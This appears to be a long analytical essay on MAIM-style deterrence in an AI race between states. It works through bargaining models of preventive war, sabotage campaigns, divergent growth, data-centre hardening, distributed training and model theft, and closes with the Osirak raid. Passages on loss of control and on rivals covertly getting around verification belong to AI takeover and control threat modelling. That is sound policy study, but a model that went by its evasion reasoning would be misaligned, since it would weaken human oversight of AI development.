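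### How fast a leader can rise in peace

Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 in every period. The leading state would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take every later pie. Fighting reduces the trailing state's payoff by a one-time amount *c*. A pie next period is worth *d* times as much as a pie today. The leading state proposes a division each period, and the trailing state accepts or fights.

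An endless series of pies is worth 1/(1 − *d*), so fighting now is worth

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*

to the trailing state. Now suppose that the leader's chance of victory will rise to *p*′ next period and stay there. From then on, the leader will offer just enough to make war not worth fighting, which is worth (1 − *p*′)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The most it can add as compensation is the whole of today's pie. The trailing state therefore keeps the peace only if

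1 + *d*[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *d*) − *c*] ≥ (1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and collecting terms gives *dp*′ ≤ *p* + *c*(1 − *d*)². The largest peaceful rise is therefore to

*p*′ = [*p* + *c*(1 − *d*)²]/*d*,

which is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rearranged.

With *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.9, the limit is 0.56. If the leader's chance of victory were about to jump to 0.95, the trailing state would fight, because fighting would be worth 4.6 and accepting only 1.09, even if it received the whole of today's pie. But the leader could rise to 0.56, wait one period, and then rise again. The table shows five such steps. Its last column gives the share that the trailing state would receive in every later period if the leader stopped rising at that point.

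| Step | Leader's chance of winning a war | Trailing state's lasting share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 9% |

A sixth step could take the leader past 0.95, the level that would have provoked a war if the leader had tried to reach it all at once. The threat of war therefore blocks a sudden leap to dominance but allows a gradual rise, with the trailing state compensated for its decline. A redline drawn at intelligence recursion would similarly block one route to dominance and leave a slower one open.

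The trailing state accepts this because it receives the entire pie for five periods. It values the whole arrangement at 4.6, exactly what it could expect from war. At a discount factor of 0.9, it values a pie thirty periods away at only about 4 per cent of one today. A government could therefore rationally agree to a deal that leaves its successors with very little.

No real leader would hand over all of its output. In the example, the leader must give up nine points of that period's pie for each percentage point it adds to its chance of victory. If it could give its rival no more than 60 per cent, its chance of victory could rise only from 0.5 to about 0.516 in the first period and would need 13 periods to pass 0.87. The pace also depends on how patient the trailing state is. Apart from a small term for the cost of war, the leader's chance of victory can grow about as fast as the trailing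 state discounts the future. If *d* were 0.99, the same rise would take about 55 periods.

Powell also considers a war that permanently destroys a fraction *f* of the pie. If both states are very patient, a single rise of size *r* leads to war when *r*(1 − *f*) > *f*. A rise from 0.5 to 0.95 would then lead to war only if the war destroyed less than about 31 per cent of the pie. Such patient states would behave in much the same way if the rise took five steps, because a few periods of compensation matter little compared with an endless future. Gradual decline can therefore still lead to war unless the trailing state cares enough about the near future for compensation to matter.

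A nuclear war could be destructive enough to change the result. In the example, the trailing state would accept even the leap to 0.95 if its losses from war exceeded 4, the value of four whole pies today. Deterrence would then fail because the trailing state would give in. This supports the critics who doubt that China would risk nuclear war to stop an American project.

The leader could also avoid a war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon compares this to classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory sometimes allowed others to make compensating gains. A leader in AI might share chips or models until its advantage was small enough for its rivals to tolerate. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests another approach, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that guides an AI system's behaviour. It warns that current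 training methods sometimes fail to produce the specified behaviour.

States may also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory. In a 1996 model by Fearon that Powell discusses, the weaker state keeps conceding and the states never fight as long as small concessions shift power only slightly, even though each concession makes the next harder to resist. War becomes possible when one concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes the military balance. Advanced chips resemble territory in this respect, since whoever holds them can use them to build more power. A trailing state might give up its position in chips a little at a time without ever facing a concession it would fight to avoid.

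### When sabotage only buys time

A state threatened by a sudden leap could use sabotage instead of war. Suppose that the leader tries to jump from 0.5 to 0.95, and that each successful sabotage operation delays it by three periods. The trailing state would receive 0.46 of the pie in each period before the leap and 0.01 in each period after it, so every period of delay is worth 0.45. One success is worth

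0.45(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.22.

If each operation was certain to work and cost less than that, the trailing state could repeat it forever and keep its 46 per cent. But if each operation had a 90 per cent chance of working and a single failure let the leap go ahead, the chance of ten successes in a row, enough to delay the leap for thirty periods, would be only 35 per cent. The leap would more likely than not have happened by the seventh attempt.

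The trailing state might still consider the campaign worthwhile. Before counting the cost of the operations, the campaign is worth 3.19 to it, about 71 per cent of the 4.5 it would gain from blocking the leap forever. The value is this high because the state discounts the future, so most of what it values falls in the early periods, when its sabotage has probably not yet failed. A policy can therefore serve a government well for a generation even if it will probably end in its rival's dominance.

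A successful leap is also worth 4.5 to the leader, so even a 10 per cent chance of one is worth 0.45, nearly half of one period's pie. The leader therefore gains by trying again unless an attempt costs more than that.

Delay comes closer to preserving the division of power if the saboteur gets a second chance to stop each leap. With two independent opportunities, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, the saboteur would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping any one leap and about a 90 per cent chance of stopping ten. In practice, the opportunities may not be independent, since a developer that finds one weakness will probably look for others. Delay can also be enough if sabotage has to work only until inspections replace it, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope they will.

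Even perfect sabotage cannot stop the trailing state's share from shrinking for other reasons. Suppose the leader's strength drifts upwards by one percentage point each period while the trailing state blocks every leap. After thirty periods, in which all ten of its sabotage attempts have succeeded, the leader's chance of winning a war is 0.80. If the drift then stops, the trailing state's lasting share is 16 per cent, and another three periods of delay are worth only 0.41 to it. It can still block leaps but has much less reason to do so, especially if the leader can now retaliate more severely.

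The trailing state could also go to war instead of using sabotage. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If each sabotage operation cost 0.3 and the trailing state had to repeat it every three periods forever, the present value of the total cost would be about 1.1, well above the one-off war cost of 0.4. With the original numbers, the trailing state would rather fight, because war is worth 4.6 to it and a sabotage campaign that works 90 per cent of the time is worth only 3.29, including what the state would still receive after a leap.

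The order can change if war is much more costly and the trailing state prefers the present division to war. With an even split and a war cost of 2, fighting is worth 3 to the trailing state and the sabotage campaign about 3.5, again before counting the cost of each operation. MAIM therefore works best when war is too costly to choose and sabotage does not lead to it. If every operation carried a high risk of escalation, sabotage would lose much of its advantage over war.

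### Investment that a rival cannot see

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, power shifts for reasons that the rising state doesn't control. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat a large shift as the result of a state's decision to invest in military power. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

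This is the best formal support for the basic idea of MAIM, since a credible threat prevents the shift without being carried out. But the result depends on visibility, which is the weakness Arnold identified in the proposal. It also concerns shifts that a state decides to bring about. In *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), Monteiro and Debs describe large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth as exceedingly rare. Ordinary growth would therefore usually produce the slower decline that a preventive threat doesn't stop.

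Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against a country that isn't arming. Sabotage could have the same effect if it brings little loss to the state carrying it out. If an operation brings a loss of 0.1, counting possible retaliation, and a gain of 1.22 when a leap is under way, it is worth carrying out whenever the trailing state thinks the chance of a leap is above about 8 per cent. With a loss of 0.6, the state would wait until it thought a leap was about as likely as not. Making sabotage easier strengthens deterrence against a secret project, but it also exposes more harmless projects to attack.

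### Models built for an AI race

The most direct model of AI sabotage is in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Root begins with the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though both would be better off cooperating, which produces the most economic growth.

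Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Fearon's example of two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight may explain the effect of repeated play. Players who meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal, but neither gunslinger can rely on doing so because he may already be dead. Root also adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

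The formal models have equilibria, but the states are not always peaceful in them. This suggests a narrower objection to MAIM than the one informal critics sometimes make, which is that it has no stable equilibrium. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, contrast MAIM with MAD, which they describe as having one. In Fearon's model, a large enough leap leads to war. In Root's first game, both states sabotage each other because neither gains by stopping alone. In Debs and Monteiro's model, restraint is an equilibrium when investment is visible and the threat of attack is strong enough. Peaceful MAIM is therefore possible in theory, but it needs conditions that a government cannot create just by announcing a threat.

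*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines when a state would deploy AGI before its rival. It compares this choice with a nuclear first strike that succeeds with probability *π*, costs *I* to carry out and brings damage *D* if it fails. The prize has to be worth at least

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*

before a strike makes sense. If *I* is 1 and *π* is 0.1, doubling the damage from 100 to 200 raises this threshold from 910 to 1,810. In the AGI race, the size of the disaster has no effect on the threshold. A state that waits doesn't reduce the risk, because its rival may cause the same disaster, so even a very frightening outcome gives it no reason to hold back.

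This result depends on neither state being able to stop the other. If a state could sabotage its rival while itself holding back, restraint would reduce the danger, and the size of the disaster would matter again. MAIM is meant to make that possible. But if sabotage only delayed the rival, the original problem would return when the delay ended.

Two other works are more hopeful about restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The model allows for any gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, including none. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China would both prefer not to develop superintelligence if it carried a non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or disruption of their own political systems. They would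 then face a trust dilemma, in which each is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to.

The disagreement with *Strategic Preemption* is largely about what happens when one state holds back. If its rival holds back too, both avoid the danger. If its rival goes ahead anyway, the restrained state faces the same danger and also loses the race. Verification and sabotage could both make mutual restraint more likely, but a promise alone would do little. *The Manhattan Trap* calls a public statement a relatively weak commitment, and expresses doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when states believe their survival is at stake. A successful moratorium would also not settle how the two states' other sources of power developed during the pause.

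All these arguments are less worrying if AI cannot produce a sudden leap in military power. Fearon doubts that it can, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AI is unlikely to end vulnerability to nuclear attack, because a threatened state could hide its weapons better, choose its moves at random or deliver warheads by means other than missiles. Even a brilliant weapon design would have to pass through factories and military organisations, where thousands of decisions would slow it down. A nuclear state could therefore survive even if its rival gained an enormous economic advantage.

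In the worked example's terms, Fearon doubts that *p* would jump to 0.95 in a war over a state's survival. That weakens the case for preventive attack, but it also leaves the trailing state's share less protected, since a rival could outgrow that state without giving it a reason to fight. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government convinced that its rival was about to make such a jump might attack even if Fearon was right.

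### Loss of control, domestic politics and third states

The worked example assumes that a state that builds superintelligence can control it. Suppose instead that the leap destroys everyone with probability *u*, and that the leader values this outcome at zero. Its future is worth 5.4 now and 9.9 after a successful leap, so it would accept a risk of up to about 45 per cent. If it valued the disaster at −100, it would accept only about 4 per cent. The risk of losing control can therefore discourage a leap without any threat from rivals, but only if leaders believe in the risk and regard extinction as much worse than defeat. The risk also gives the trailing state a reason to sabotage a project even if the leader offers generous compensation.

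Treating each state as a single person also hides domestic obstacles to a deal. Some group within the state has to provide the compensation, and the government that promises it may not be able to bind the next one. Powell describes cases in which domestic factions cannot commit to a division among themselves, so their country goes to war even though a unified state would not. In an AI race, companies might resist sharing their models, and a ruling party might reject a deal that benefits its country but threatens its own hold on power. These pressures could make even slow decline harder to negotiate than the formula suggests.

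A third state gives the leader a second potential saboteur to worry about. Two are more likely than one to stop a leap, unless each leaves the risk and expense to the other. But the leader also has two rivals to compensate, and it can offer everything it has to only one of them. If both Russia and China could fight or sabotage, compensation that satisfied China might leave too little for Russia. A deal between the two strongest powers would then leave both exposed to the state they excluded.

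These models also keep the pie the same size, while the main economic promise of AI is a much larger pie. In the example, suppose that the leap to 0.95 multiplied every later pie by 12 and that a war beforehand prevented this growth. The trailing state would then accept the leap even without compensation, though its later share would be only about 4.7 per cent. It would receive about 0.56 in each later period instead of 0.46, making it richer than before but far weaker relative to its rival. A government that cared mainly about wealth might welcome that bargain, but one that cared about relative power would still have reason to fight.

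## Projections of growth and technical change during a standoff

The bargaining models suggest that a trailing state has the most trouble resisting a rival that rises slowly, and MAIM leaves plenty of room for such a rise. It forbids an intelligence recursion but lets states compete in chips, drones, factory automation and everyday uses of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage this competition and explain how it could shift power. They expect a nation's strength to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on, because capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce and a state with more chips can run more of them.

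In an invented example, states A and B begin with equal economies. A's output then grows by 30 per cent a year and B's by 20 per cent, and neither attempts a recursion. The ratio of A's output to B's therefore rises by about 8.3 per cent a year (1.3/1.2). A's share of their combined output reaches 69 per cent after ten years, 83 per cent after twenty and 92 per cent after thirty. B still prospers, and its economy is 38 times its original size after twenty years. A's share never rises by more than two percentage points in a year, so B never sees a leap that would justify sabotage.

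The shift is fast only because growth is fast. If A's economy grew by 3 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, A would need about 164 years to reach 83 per cent. Monteiro and Debs described large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth as exceedingly rare, but they were writing about economies that grew at ordinary rates.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A's advantage could also widen over time. Tom Davidson argues this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought that he calls speculative. He considers a world in which AGI has automated both mental and physical work, so an economy can expand its labour supply by building chips and robots, then use that labour to produce more output. Growth may then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson acknowledges that most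 economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, the growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies it to two countries that start with 60 and 40 per cent of their combined output and do not trade with or copy each other.

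| Year | A's share | A's annual growth rate | B's annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 86% | 60% | 10% |
| 16 | 93% | 150% | 11% |
| 16.5 | 98% | 600% | 12% |

Soon afterwards the equation gives A infinite output, so a real economy would have to stop following it before then. The important question is how fast growth can become before it reaches physical limits. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He finds it plausible that AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

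If countries trade extensively, growth depends on the size of the whole trading area. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A quarter cannot grow eightfold, but the estimate makes sense if the rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from one third to eight thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

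However, no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would still leave the largest economy ahead. A country growing that fast would recover quickly, so it might accept the loss, or threaten a break to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

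A coalition might also hesitate to outgrow everyone else because some of its members could later do the same to the rest. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a bloc united by a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent part of it from breaking away.

A lead gained in this way might be temporary, because other countries could catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could stay ahead permanently, even after its rivals had matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources, but even that share would make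 its lead permanent.

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, which is the subject of MAIM. Outgrowing the world requires no aggression and breaks no international norm, so the regime as proposed gives rivals no clear right to stop it. However, the fastest version would be hard to distinguish from a forbidden recursion. AI research is mental work, so a state with AGI could start a recursion whenever it chose, and its rivals would have to check that it was using its AI systems to design robots and not better AI. Slower growth, as in the first example, avoids this difficulty because AI can make one economy grow faster than another long before it can replace every worker.

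### Copying, theft and trade

Davidson considers technological diffusion, the spread of technology from one country to another, the most serious objection to his argument. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology already developed elsewhere. Trailing countries could do the same with AI by learning from products and published results, training their own models on a foreign model's answers, and taking apart imported robots. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

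Those companies would have strong reasons to sell. AI supplies mental labour, which is most valuable alongside workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they build, would be in Germany, where the government could tax their output. He concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

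Copying a leading country's technology may be too slow to matter if that country advances fast enough. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that engineers who dismantle a foreign product work at human speed. If the leader advances at 100 times the normal pace, a copy that takes a year to make is a century of normal progress behind. Davidson replies that the copiers would also have AI, which should speed up copying as much as invention. The reader, however, was picturing a world in which only one country had superintelligence. Davidson estimates that in such a world, a six-month lead during a very fast recursion might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He concedes that copying could then fail, at least until the recursion levelled off.

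This exchange gives a reason to value MAIM even as a way to protect states' shares of power. If the threat of sabotage prevents a recursion, it also prevents the conditions in which copying fails, so trailing states keep a chance to catch up by ordinary means.

In the first example, let *r* be the natural logarithm of A's output divided by B's. Without copying, *r* rises by 0.08 a year. If copying closes a fraction *φ* of this gap each year, the gap stops growing when *r* = 0.08/*φ*.

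| Part of the gap that copying closes each year | A's share after 20 years | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | Approaches 100% |
| 5% | 74% | 83% |
| 10% | 67% | 69% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% |

If a trailing state copies the leader's technology, even fairly slowly, the leader's lead eventually stops growing, but it does not disappear. A leader that halves the rate of copying through export controls or secrecy ends up with a much larger lead. A trailing state's long-run share could therefore depend more on trade policy than on its ability to sabotage data centres.

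Stealing AI models works faster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the best-resourced state operations. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that quick fixes could raise them to level four or five within a few months. A competent thief may therefore never fall far behind in model quality. But, as Delaney noted, it may have too little computing power to compete even with the same models. Theft also depends on the same poor security that makes sabotage possible, so B could lose the ability to do either at about the same time.

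Trade gives some trailing states more durable leverage. Davidson suggests that a company like ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI developer, wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. The commenter replies that a superintelligent developer could buy the company or hire away its staff. That reply is less persuasive during a standoff in which nobody has superintelligence. However, few countries have a company like ASML.

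B could also try to enforce a broader redline, such as the limits on chips that Abecassis prefers, but it would have to threaten ordinary commerce in peacetime. It would also have to choose a threshold for acting. If it objected when A reached 60 per cent of their combined output, it would have to act after about five years, when B would be two and a half times as rich as at the start. B's government might then struggle to persuade its citizens to risk a war, and A would become more formidable with each year that B waited.

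### A long contest in which leaders can fall behind

Researchers at RAND question whether being first would bring lasting rewards. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes AI competition as a "diffusion marathon" and criticises American officials for preparing for a sprint to AGI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to adopt AI in the economy and in national security organisations. A country could lead in some of these races while trailing in others.

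Ding uses "diffusion" mainly for the spread of a technology through a country's own economy, whereas Davidson uses it for the spread between countries. Spread between countries helps trailing states catch up, but a country that is much better than others at using a technology pulls ahead of them. Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that this second mechanism has historically been central to the rise and fall of great powers. If he is right, the growth rates in the first example may depend more on how well factories, hospitals and offices use AI than on which country has the best laboratory, but they may still differ by ten points. He cautioned that his testimony had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security, such as a sudden advance in weapons.

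It is not clear which state would grow faster. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding considers China much weaker at diffusion than people commonly think. But the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI at scale. This uncertainty may help the standoff last, because a state that expects to grow faster has less reason to attack.

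An early leader's own accidents could also hold it back. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects failures of AI systems to become a regular cost of using them, as they spread through complicated networks that people only partly understand. These failures reduce a country's net gain from AI. A runner-up could learn from the leader's mistakes, avoid some of the development costs and eventually accumulate larger gains. In two hypothetical cases, Jackson gives the runner-up a later start but 5 per cent lower costs, and it overtakes the leader in both.

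The result depends on how much countries lose to accidents. Suppose that AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year and that the leader has a five-year head start. If the leader loses 95 a year to accidents, its net gain is 5 while the runner-up's is 9.75, and the runner-up catches up about ten years after the leader began. If the leader loses 80 a year, catching up takes 30 years, and if it loses 50, it takes 105. A small advantage in resilience is decisive only when AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more, which is the range Jackson chose for the illustration. The calculation also leaves out reinvestment, and a leader that put its early gains into more chips and factories would be harder to catch.

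Jackson's argument is stronger when accidents affect growth. If failures reduce A's growth by ten points a year more than B's, both economies in the first example grow at 20 per cent and the division stays even. If the two states instead swapped growth rates after ten years, they would be equal again after twenty. Repeated swaps would keep power divided without any sabotage, though a trailing state could not count on them. The RAND work shows that an early lead may not last, but if a runner-up overtakes the leader and keeps pulling ahead, one leader has replaced another and power is still not divided.

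### How sabotage could stop working

Growth also affects the threat of sabotage, because a richer state can afford more protection. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a data centre is impractical today. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground or to add many more chips later. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

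These obstacles are much easier to overcome for a state growing at 30 per cent a year. If A began with an annual output of $20 trillion, a $500 billion bunker would cost it 2.5 per cent of a year's output. Ten years later, the same bunker would cost less than 0.2 per cent. Even if the project had to be ten times larger by then, A could afford it more easily than at the start. B could afford stronger weapons too, but its budget would fall further behind what A could spend on stopping them.

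A state can also disperse its work through distributed training, in which distant data centres each handle part of the job and exchange results over a network. This is harder than training in one building because the sites have to stay coordinated. Suppose a project with a year of work left uses ten equal sites. Losing one would delay it by about six weeks if the others kept going at full speed. To delay it by at least six months, a saboteur would have to keep four sites out of action until the work was finished. But dispersal adds staff, equipment and connections to protect, and if every site runs the same software, one flaw could expose them all. Dispersal therefore protects better against missiles than against a well-designed cyberattack.

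Falling computing requirements may matter more than either. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same AI performance with less computing power, and as *Against racing to AGI* points out, this progress does not depend on large clusters in particular places. The table shows how many chips a hypothetical project that needs a million today would need later, using the same chips, under three assumed rates of improvement.

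| Computing needed for the same result halves every | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 980 chips | 1 chip |
| 12 months | About 31,000 | About 980 |
| 24 months | About 177,000 | About 31,000 |

After ten years, the slowest and fastest rates give results that differ by a factor of more than 30,000. Rivals would still have a large facility to look for at the slowest rate, but at the fastest a recursion might fit in an ordinary office, and better chips would shrink it further. A recursion could produce still faster gains. In a discussion with a commenter, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during such a period would mean roughly a millionfold difference in effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency.

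Large data centres would still be useful, because a state trying to stay ahead would want as many chips as it could get. But the deterrence regime has to prevent even the smallest dangerous recursion, which rivals could miss while watching the largest data centres. If recursion needed fewer chips, more states could also attempt it, and states would have more rivals to watch.

The effect of AI on cybersecurity is harder to predict. A developer could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software, and to monitor its staff and buildings. Attackers could use AI to find the same flaws first. *Against racing to AGI* treats the balance between attack and defence as unknown, and adds that it matters especially between states, whose resources are closer to equal than those of a company and a criminal gang. The paper also observes that few cyberattacks have had a very large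 effect, even in wars involving leading cyber powers, which suggests that severe, well-aimed damage was already difficult to inflict before AI improved anyone's defences.

If attack and defence benefit equally from AI, the state with the better AI may still gain an advantage in both. As it automated its laboratories, its rival would also have fewer people there to spy on or bribe. A commenter on Davidson's essay thinks this would largely end human espionage. The lagging state's best countermeasure would be to steal the leading state's models and use them to attack, which works only while the leading state's security is still poor.

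### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect these changes to make deterrence more dangerous before they end it, because once covert sabotage stopped working, only military strikes would be left. A government worried about a rival's project would then have to accept it or fire missiles.

That government would also have worse information, because stronger security keeps out spies as well as saboteurs. The authors imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the state considers a missile strike, which would risk nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that this could happen even if covert sabotage did not fail completely. It would be enough for one frightened state to lose the ability to do sufficient damage without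 a strike, and a weaker cyber power would probably lose that ability first.

A state may be most tempted to attack just before covert sabotage stops working. Suppose that B can disrupt A's project today but expects a new facility to put the project out of reach in three years. B faces the sudden loss of bargaining power that leads to preventive war in Fearon's and Powell's models, and A cannot credibly promise not to use the facility for a recursion. B might sabotage the construction site even without evidence of a recursion. If B waited and then decided that missiles were too risky, A would be free to proceed. So the same technical change could lead to a precarious standoff or to A's delayed dominance, depending on how much risk B was willing to take.

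The authors think an unrestrained race would also make nuclear war more likely, and they cannot say whether that or deterrence is worse, so they do not conclude that states should abandon deterrence. Deterrence could still give states time to make AI safer and to negotiate. But the authors expect it to be temporary because the technology keeps changing, and they consider eventual escalation quite plausible if rivals do nothing to reduce the threats they pose to each other.

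### A promise to stay vulnerable

Defenders of MAIM answer that states could agree to remain vulnerable, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings against fortifying data centres. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article goes further and suggests that states could keep their computing centralised even after they no longer needed to, and disclose how much they had, where it was and what it was doing. A state could enforce some of this alone, for instance by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre, but other parts would need every state's consent.

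The same commenter accepts that a state could subvert the arrangement by hardening, dispersal or concealment, or by threatening all-out retaliation for any sabotage. They call this threat "effective hardening" because it protects a data centre without physical defences. A leading state could issue the threat on the same day it broke its promise.

Whether a leader would break the promise depends on what it stood to lose. Suppose it cares only about its share of power, and a successful breakout would give it everything while a failed one would leave it with nothing. A leader with half of the total would then need a better than even chance of success, and one with 83 per cent would need a better than 83 per cent chance. On these assumptions, a leader that was already outgrowing its rival would become more cautious, since it could get most of what it wanted by waiting. But if a failed breakout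 only returned it to its previous position, even a small chance of success would be worth taking, provided the attempt took few resources. Whether the promise holds therefore depends on B's ability to punish a breakout, which may shrink as A grows. The promise would be most reliable in the early years, while B could still hurt A badly.

Some commitments would be easier to keep than others. A promise not to bury data centres could work reasonably well for as long as large data centres mattered, because a bunker takes years to build and is difficult to hide. Rivals could object long before it was finished.

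A promise not to improve security is much less believable, since it is hard to build a defence that stops a criminal gang but reliably admits a foreign intelligence service. Frelinger and Mueller want more resilience partly to avoid disrupting American technological progress, and Jackson recommends it as a source of national advantage. A state that followed their advice for economic reasons alone would probably still weaken its rivals' ability to sabotage it. The leading state would then abandon mutual vulnerability through a series of sensible investments, without ever deciding to break its promise.

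Falling computing requirements would be even harder to cover with a promise, because a government cannot make its researchers forget a more efficient method. It could keep 99 per cent of its chips in large, exposed data centres and still have enough elsewhere for a recursion. If a country owned ten million chips and a recursion needed 31,000, as in the middle row of the table after five years, it would have to hide only about 0.3 per cent of them. Inspectors would need to account for nearly every advanced chip in the country and know what each large group of them was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day carry out such inspections without revealing secrets, even if AI development comes to need less computing power, but they describe the idea as speculative.

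## The historical record of sabotage against weapons programmes

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and these attacks are the closest thing to a practical test of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja made their comparison with Iran in September 2025, three months after American and Israeli aircraft bombed its nuclear sites and five months before a longer war began. Whether such attacks preserve a balance of power depends less on how long they initially delay the target's programme than on where the programme stands ten years later and what the attacker has lost by then.

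### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq and that had not yet started operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and started one because of it. Losing the reactor also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to a nuclear weapons capability. Admirers of the raid, by contrast, credit it with denying Saddam Hussein a bomb.

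When Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq was still some way from a bomb. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq wanted Osirak to provide the know-how it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor outside international monitoring. It did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. According to the Arms Control Association, the programme was also drifting, Saddam had arrested two of his senior nuclear scientists, and the war with Iran was draining the country's resources.

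The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts that after the raid, Saddam committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, estimated that the workforce reached 12,000 within six years, but that is one man's estimate. The political scientist Scott Silverstone cites the raid as an example of a "preventive war paradox", in which a militarily successful attack makes the attacker less secure in the long term.

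A raid delays a programme only if it increases the remaining work by a larger factor than the government then increases its effort. Suppose that losing the reactor doubled the work Iraq had left. With ten times the staff and money, Iraq would still have finished sooner than it would have without the raid, unless output per scientist and per dinar fell below a fifth of its earlier level. Such a fall is possible given the inefficiency that Braut-Hegghammer describes, so the raid could have delayed the programme even though it increased Iraq's determination. A leading AI company that already spends billions on hardware would find it harder to increase its spending tenfold, though its government might add money.

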